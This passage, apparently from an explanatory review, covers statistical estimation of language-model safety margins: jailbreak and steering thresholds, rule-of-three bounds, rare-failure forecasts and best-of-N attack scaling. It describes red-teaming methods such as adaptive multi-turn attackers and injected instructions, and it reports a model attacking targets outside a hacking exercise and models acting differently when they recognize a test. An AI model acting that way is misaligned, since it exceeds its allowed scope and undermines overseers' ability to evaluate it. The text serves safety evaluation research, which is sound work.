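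The grid of tested strengths was coarse. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 features that reached the target did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5. A recorded value of 5 means only that 3 was too weak and 5 was enough.

Khan and colleagues also tried to predict these strengths without any steering. Features tended to need less strength when many other features pointed in similar directions. The rank correlation reached −0.546 in Gemma-2-9B, but was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and vanished among the responsive features in Qwen3-8B. This geometric relationship explained at most 7% of the variation in the size of the required strength, so it can help researchers choose which features to test first but can't replace the tests. In one comparison, it ranked features better than a trial at a strength of 1 did (−0.435 against −0.339).

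The keyword scorer probably made the measured thresholds too high. It caught only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge found. If it missed the same share everywhere, the true refusal rate would have had to rise by about 17 points for the scorer to record a rise of 10.

### When nothing fails

Depending on the model and layer, between 0% and 46% of the features Khan and colleagues tested never reached the target. The thresholds for these features are censored, so the tester should report each one as "above 20" instead of recording it as 20 or leaving it out.

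In the layer with 46% censored, the reported median strength of 5 covers only the 54 features that reached the target. The median of all 100 would fall between the 50th and 51st, near the highest strengths among those 54. A median can still be calculated when some values are censored, but an average can't, because it depends on how far above 20 the missing values are. If a model never fails at any pressure tested, a fitted curve can't supply a threshold either, and the data support only a lower bound.

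### How uncertain is the threshold?

Testers can estimate a confidence interval for a threshold by resampling. *Stereoscopic Vision in the Absence of the Lateral Occipital Cortex* used the fitted curve to simulate a new set of answers, analyzed them like the real ones, and recorded the new threshold. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the simulated thresholds gives a 95% interval. For staircase data, each simulation should rerun the staircase, because the answers determine which pressures come next.

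Twelve trials leave a wide interval. Even if the tester knew the slope in the example, the interval would extend nearly three turns on either side of the estimate, and halving that width would take about four times as many trials.

This method assumes that the fitted curve has the right shape. Isotonic regression, which *Optimal programmed intermittent epidural bolus volume for dural puncture epidural labor analgesia* used to refine its estimate, assumes only that the failure rate never falls as pressure rises. If equal numbers of trials at four increasing pressures give failure rates of 10%, 30%, 20% and 60%, isotonic regression replaces the middle two with 25%. The threshold then lies between the third and fourth pressures.

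### One threshold for each question

A staircase that uses a different question for each test can give a meaningless estimate. Suppose the model always fails on half the questions from 4 turns onward and on the other half only from 20. Between 4 and 20 turns, it fails 50% of the time, so the staircase moves up and down at random within that range. It might well produce an estimate of 12 turns, though no question has a threshold near 12.

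It is safer to estimate a threshold for each question and then look at how the thresholds are spread. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, for example, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they could see faint patterns in images. They worded the question in 25 ways and fitted a separate curve for each wording and each fineness of pattern before averaging. The estimates depended heavily on the wording, although the images were the same. The study tested vision, but wording could shift a safety threshold too.

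### When the search goes wrong

All these methods assume that more pressure means more failures. In Cao and colleagues' steering experiment, coherent harmful answers peaked at 37% and then became rarer as the output became incoherent. An ordinary staircase that counted everything else as safe would have kept increasing the steering strength past the peak, because harmful answers were never the majority. Heyman and Vandeputte also found ranges where stronger steering reduced both coherence and the trait they wanted, so a binary search on the trait score could have landed on the wrong side of the peak. A coarse sweep of the whole range, with incoherent answers counted separately, would reveal this problem before the search begins.

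Adaptive pressure causes a different problem. If a simulated user presses harder whenever the model wavers, ten turns no longer means the same pressure in every trial. Cheng and colleagues' simulated patients got models to cross a boundary about twice as fast when the patients adapted as when they followed a plan. A threshold found with an adaptive user depends on both the user and the model, so it may change if either is replaced. The user also has to begin each trial with no memory of earlier ones. If it remembers which arguments worked, later trials will be harder than earlier ones with the same number of turns, and the staircase will drift downward even though the model hasn't changed.

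## Can a safety margin be estimated before deployment?

A safety margin depends on the pressure a model will face in use and the pressure at which it fails too often. Developers can guess the first from how people used earlier models. A staircase search for the second finds the pressure at which half of all answers are unsafe, but nobody would tolerate a failure rate that high.

### Why 50% is the wrong place to measure from

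In the worked example of the belief-updating formula (b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5), the log-odds of failure after N in-context examples are −6 + √N. To find where the failure rate reaches a tolerable rate p, we set the log-odds equal to ln(p/(1 − p)) and solve for N:

N = [(ln(p/(1 − p)) − b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For p = 50% the logarithm is zero, so N is 6², or 36. For p = 1% it is about −4.6, so N is 1.4², or about 2. If users' prompts contain up to 10 examples, the margin below the 50% threshold is 26 examples. But a prompt with 10 examples is already 8 past the 1% threshold, and the model fails on 5.5% of such prompts.

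Subtracting a fixed amount from the threshold doesn't give the 1% point either. These three imaginary models all have α = 0.5 and a threshold of 36 examples:

| b | γ | Failure rate, no examples | Failure rate, 10 examples | 1% point | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.5 | 4.7% | 19% | None | 36 |
| −6 | 1 | 0.25% | 5.5% | 2 | 36 |
| −12 | 2 | 0.0006% | 0.34% | 14 | 36 |

A tester who knew only the threshold would rate the three models as equally safe.

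### How much a clean test proves

A 1% failure rate is easy to miss. A model tested at the pressure where it fails 1% of the time still passes 50 tests in a row about 60% of the time. A model that fails at rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Ruling out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence takes about 3/p tests with no failures, because setting this probability to 5% gives n ≈ −ln(0.05)/p, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. If a model passes all n tests, its failure rate is therefore below about 3/n at the same confidence level, which statisticians call the rule of three.

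| Claim about the failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |
| Below one in a million | About 3 million |

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the argument to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that there is no risk. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test would find no events less than 5% of the time.

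If the failure rate never falls as pressure rises, an upper bound on it at one pressure also holds at every lower pressure. A tester can therefore run 299 fresh trials at each of several rising pressures and stop at the first failure. The last pressure at which all 299 trials passed is a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the 1% point, the pressure at which the failure rate reaches 1%.

This procedure often makes a model look worse than it is. The model in the worked example fails at a quarter of the tolerable rate when given no examples, but it would get through 299 trials without a failure only 48% of the time. Running 473 trials and allowing one failure supports the same claim, and the model would pass that test 67% of the time.

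A clean test also gives no lower limit above zero on the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when testers observe no harmful answers, the standard exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, puts the lower end of the range at zero. A model with a clean result in 299 trials could therefore never fail, or could fail almost 1% of the time.

If all 299 trials repeat one question, the bound applies only to that question. If each trial uses a different question, the bound applies to the average failure rate across questions, and the model could still fail every time on a small share of them.

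### Telling a safe model from a safer one

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one, which can take more tests than ruling out a single failure rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strongly finding no failures in 520 tests favors one failure rate over another twice as high. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures.) Kaur chose 520 because it is the size of AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts.

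If the two candidate rates are 0.5% and 1%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower one, which is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. If they are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so a developer learns almost nothing about which rate is right. Raising that ratio to 10 would take about 4,600 clean tests.

Even a test run with one failure can be evidence for the lower of two possible failure rates. If the rate is either 0.5% or 1%, we would expect about three or five failures in 520 tests, so a single failure is about seven times as likely at the lower rate. If the rate is either 0.05% or 0.1%, a single failure is more likely at the higher rate.

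Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Suppose a model has one of two possible rates of catastrophic harm, and the higher is below about 1 in 72,000. Even 100,000 tests without such harm can't double the odds that the model has the lower rate.

Choosing a better test can help more than running more tests. If a procedure makes 90% of unsafe models fail but only 10% of safe ones, a single clean result is nine times as likely to come from a given safe model as from a given unsafe one. Equally strong evidence would take about 4,400 clean prompts if safe models failed on 0.05% of prompts and unsafe models on 0.1%. But if the procedure makes 90% of both kinds fail, a clean result doesn't help distinguish them. Raising the pressure makes failures more common, so a few trials at high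 pressure could in principle replace thousands at low pressure. Testers would first need to know how often safe and unsafe models fail at that pressure, and Kaur's figures are only illustrative.

### Forecasting the worst query

Some failures are too rare to test for directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure. To estimate such rates, testers have to use information from safe answers.

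*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses estimates of each query's failure probability to gauge a model's safety margin before deployment. Two queries might both get a safe answer in a test, even if one has a 1% chance of an unsafe answer and the other has a one-in-a-million chance. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise with the number of queries, because a larger set is more likely to contain an unusually risky query.

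They estimate the failure probability p of each query in a small test set and convert it to a score that rises with p:

score = −ln(−ln p)

According to extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, the share of values above a given level eventually shrinks exponentially as the level rises for many distributions. If this holds for the highest scores, the logarithm of that share falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

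The riskiest of n queries should have roughly the score that only one query in n exceeds. They therefore extend the line until the share reaches 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back to a probability:

p = e^(−e^(−score))

The forecast score goes up by the same amount each time the number of queries increases tenfold, which means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time. Suppose it halves, and that the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of an unsafe answer:

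| Number of queries | Failure probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 32% |

A tester who asked 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failures. But among 100,000 queries, we would expect one that fails about a third of the times it is asked.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across their experiments, the forecasts covered up to three orders of magnitude more queries than the tests.

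In the main experiment, which used two Claude models and their versions before safety training, the forecast for the riskiest query was off by a factor of about 50 on average. Some very large misses raised that average. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, as were 86% of those that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average absolute error was under two percentage points, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the experiment measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which was usually tiny.

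Underestimating risk is worse for safety than overestimating it. The method, which fits only the highest scores, underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The gap was larger for forecasts of how many queries would have a failure probability above a set level, such as 50%, although too few test queries exceeded these levels to measure the number directly. The first method's forecasts were off by an average factor of six or seven, and the simpler method's by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, because a curve that fits typical queries well can fit the riskiest ones badly.

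A smaller but more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated probabilities from repeated answers and counted any answer that contained a key piece of harmful information as a failure. The forecasts for the riskiest query were off by 17 percentage points on average, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether its failure probability would exceed 50%. The forecasts are useful as a warning but too imprecise to certify a 1% limit.

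Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with 7,725 differently worded versions of 309 harmful queries. Estimates from a random 30% of the versions reliably predicted the chance of encountering one above various risk levels in the other 70%. This is a much shorter extrapolation, to little more than twice as many versions. A random split also leaves versions of most queries in both groups, so it tests new wordings more than new queries.

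Developers could also try to make the risk easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents so that the extreme-value method can use a small set of tasks to predict their worst results on a large set. It warns that some other accurate ways to estimate rare failures deliberately cause many of them during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe.

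All these forecasts predict risk over more queries at the same pressure. A forecast based on one-turn conversations could be accurate for a million more of them without predicting behavior at the fiftieth turn of a long conversation. To estimate a safety margin, testers would have to repeat the forecast at several pressures and find the pressure at which the predicted risk exceeds the tolerable rate.

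### Many attempts at the same request

The tolerable rate of unsafe answers depends on how many attempts a user gets. If a developer will accept a 1% chance that a user gets at least one unsafe answer in 100 attempts, the chance per attempt has to stay below about 0.01%. The third model in the first table reaches a 1% chance per attempt at 14 examples, but it reaches 0.01% at only 2.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the effect of many independent attempts from a smaller number. Assuming that each request's measured success rate will continue doesn't work for requests that never succeeded in the test, because it predicts that they never will. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least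 once in 1,000.

They instead assume that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best explains the counts. If S(k) is the share of requests that have not succeeded after k attempts, this assumption leads to a power law for large k. A forecast from k₀ tested attempts is then:

S(k) = S(k₀) × (k₀/k)^q

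The exponent q comes from the fitted curve. Solving for k gives the number of attempts at which only a chosen share of requests, S*, still hold:

k = k₀ × (S(k₀)/S*)^(1/q)

Suppose safe behavior still holds on 10% of requests after 200 attempts. That share would fall to 5% after 400 attempts if q = 1, and after 800 if q = 0.5. A smaller exponent therefore means slower growth in risk. Feng and colleagues write the opposite when they explain the formula, but this result follows from the formula itself.

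One test on Llama-3.1-8B used 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts it would take for 95% of requests to succeed at least once. The prediction was 466 attempts and the observed number was 484. Two other predictions were less accurate, at 382 attempts against 320 observed and 197 against 223. The first of these errors is the dangerous kind, because the model gave way sooner than predicted. None of the three is a long extrapolation, since even 484 is less than two and a half times the number tested.

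A tougher test used 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict what share of the requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The average error across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious approach. In the same data, one kind of attack succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a single attempt is a poor basis for comparing attacks.

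### Is it really a power law?

The forecast depends on how many requests have very low success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average over requests follows a power law only if the distribution of success rates also follows a power law near zero, which requires enough very resistant requests in the right proportions. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law. Every request to it succeeded within the attempts allowed, so there was no long tail of resistant requests, and the share of requests the model still resisted fell faster than any power law.

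In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the power-law exponent usually keeps growing with the number of attempts. In Biroli's model, this happens because the logarithms of the success rates follow a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely resistant requests than a beta distribution does. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of settling. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to the first 100 attempts will overestimate how many requests the language model still refuses after 10,000.

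Biroli tested this on two small Qwen models with 400 harmful prompts, fitting each formula to at most 100 variations of each prompt and checking it on up to 10,000. Biroli's formula was off by a factor of about 1.2 on average in predicting the share still holding, and the beta formula was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. Under other judges, a simple power law was off by factors of up to 20.

These results are more compatible with those of Feng and colleagues than they seem. On the smaller Qwen model, the two formulas were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and Feng and colleagues went no further than 1,000. The two papers also measure error differently. Predicting that 2% of requests will hold when only 1% do is an error of one percentage point, but also a factor of two. Such an error is acceptable for estimating overall risk, but not if a developer relies on the last few requests holding.

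Other researchers had reported that the power law gives way to a much faster, exponential decline at large numbers of attempts. Biroli shows that a limited set of prompts can produce this change, which could be mistaken for a collapse in the model's resistance. The power-law decline requires a mix of prompts on which the model still resists. Once only the most resistant prompt is left, the total follows that prompt's exponential curve. When Biroli used random subsets of the prompts, the change came later in larger subsets, as expected if the test set causes it rather than the model.

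Biroli's study was limited to one set of English prompts and open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When humans checked answers that the main judge had flagged on one model, they found only 14% were actually harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The formula extrapolated about as well with the stricter judge, but the absolute rates changed greatly, so the number of attempts at which a model appears to fail depends heavily on the judge.

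### What the estimates take for granted

Every estimate so far assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted numbers describe a particular set of requests and may change with another. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and suggest using past traffic or a small public trial to make this assumption more likely to hold. But past traffic can't include uses that only a more capable model makes possible.

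The forecasts also assume that the curve keeps its form beyond the tested range. The clean-test bound does not rely on this assumption, but it does not cover higher pressures. The guarantee for noise added to a model's weights does not rely on it either, but becomes useless after a tiny change to the weights. A formula fitted only to tests below a true jump would not predict the jump.

Finally, the calculations for repeated attempts assume that the user learns nothing between attempts. With a constant 0.1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 9.5%. If the user learns enough from each refusal to raise the odds of success by 5%, that chance rises to 92%. Biroli states that the mathematical model does not describe attacks that improve step by step. In the conversation tests described earlier, adaptive users caused failures much sooner than scripted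 ones. Kaur points out that a model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, in which case more tests of the same kind add little information.

### What developers report

Developers publish safety results for new models in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some of the measurements needed to estimate a safety margin. In one test, attackers adapt over several turns, and OpenAI plots how often the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. In another, attackers hide instructions in outside material to redirect the model while it works as an agent. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A third test simulates long conversations about mental health, but OpenAI reports the share of safe messages, not the share of safe conversations.

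The largest test replayed 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct (0.063%), none at the highest severity level, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, finding no highest-severity failures in 54,218 tests rules out rates of such failures above about 1 in 18,000. That bound applies only to failures the automated monitor can recognize and to similar tasks, and OpenAI cautions that use outside the company may differ. Each replay generated only the final turn of a fixed conversation, so the test couldn't show whether the new model's own earlier mistakes would have led to worse ones.

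A model that never crosses a boundary in one test may still cross one in another. When OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra very difficult hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby, the model never attacked it. In simulated hacking exercises designed by the UK AI Security Institute, the same model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Stating more explicitly that the internet was off limits reduced this to 2 of 500. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute is unsure how it would act in a real one. OpenAI writes that a zero attack rate in its own test does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

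Anthropic's cards compare a new model's behavior in long conversations with that of earlier models. In June 2026, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 and found the model's overall performance comparable to Sonnet 4.6's. In July, it reported that Opus 5's multi-turn behavior was in line with Opus 4.8's, and added multi-turn tests on elections. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5, and that safety instructions in the system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests in both short and long conversations. These comparisons can reveal a decline from one model to the next, but two models that do equally well at the tested length may have very different 1% points beyond it.

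Reported results of zero are hard to compare even when developers give the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected zero and near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted different tasks with 30 attempts at each. Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. If a developer reports 0% without the number of tests or a rounding rule, readers can't be sure there were no failures.

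A safety margin is how much more pressure a model could take before its failure rate passed a given limit, and none of these results measures that. A developer could establish a modest margin with the methods above. Suppose 299 fresh conversations with a specified simulated user all reach turn 50 without an unsafe reply, and real conversations of that kind rarely go beyond turn 20. The developer could then report, with 95% confidence, a margin of at least 30 turns before the failure rate passes 1% for that kind of user. Making the same claim for a 0.01% failure rate would take almost 30,000 conversations.
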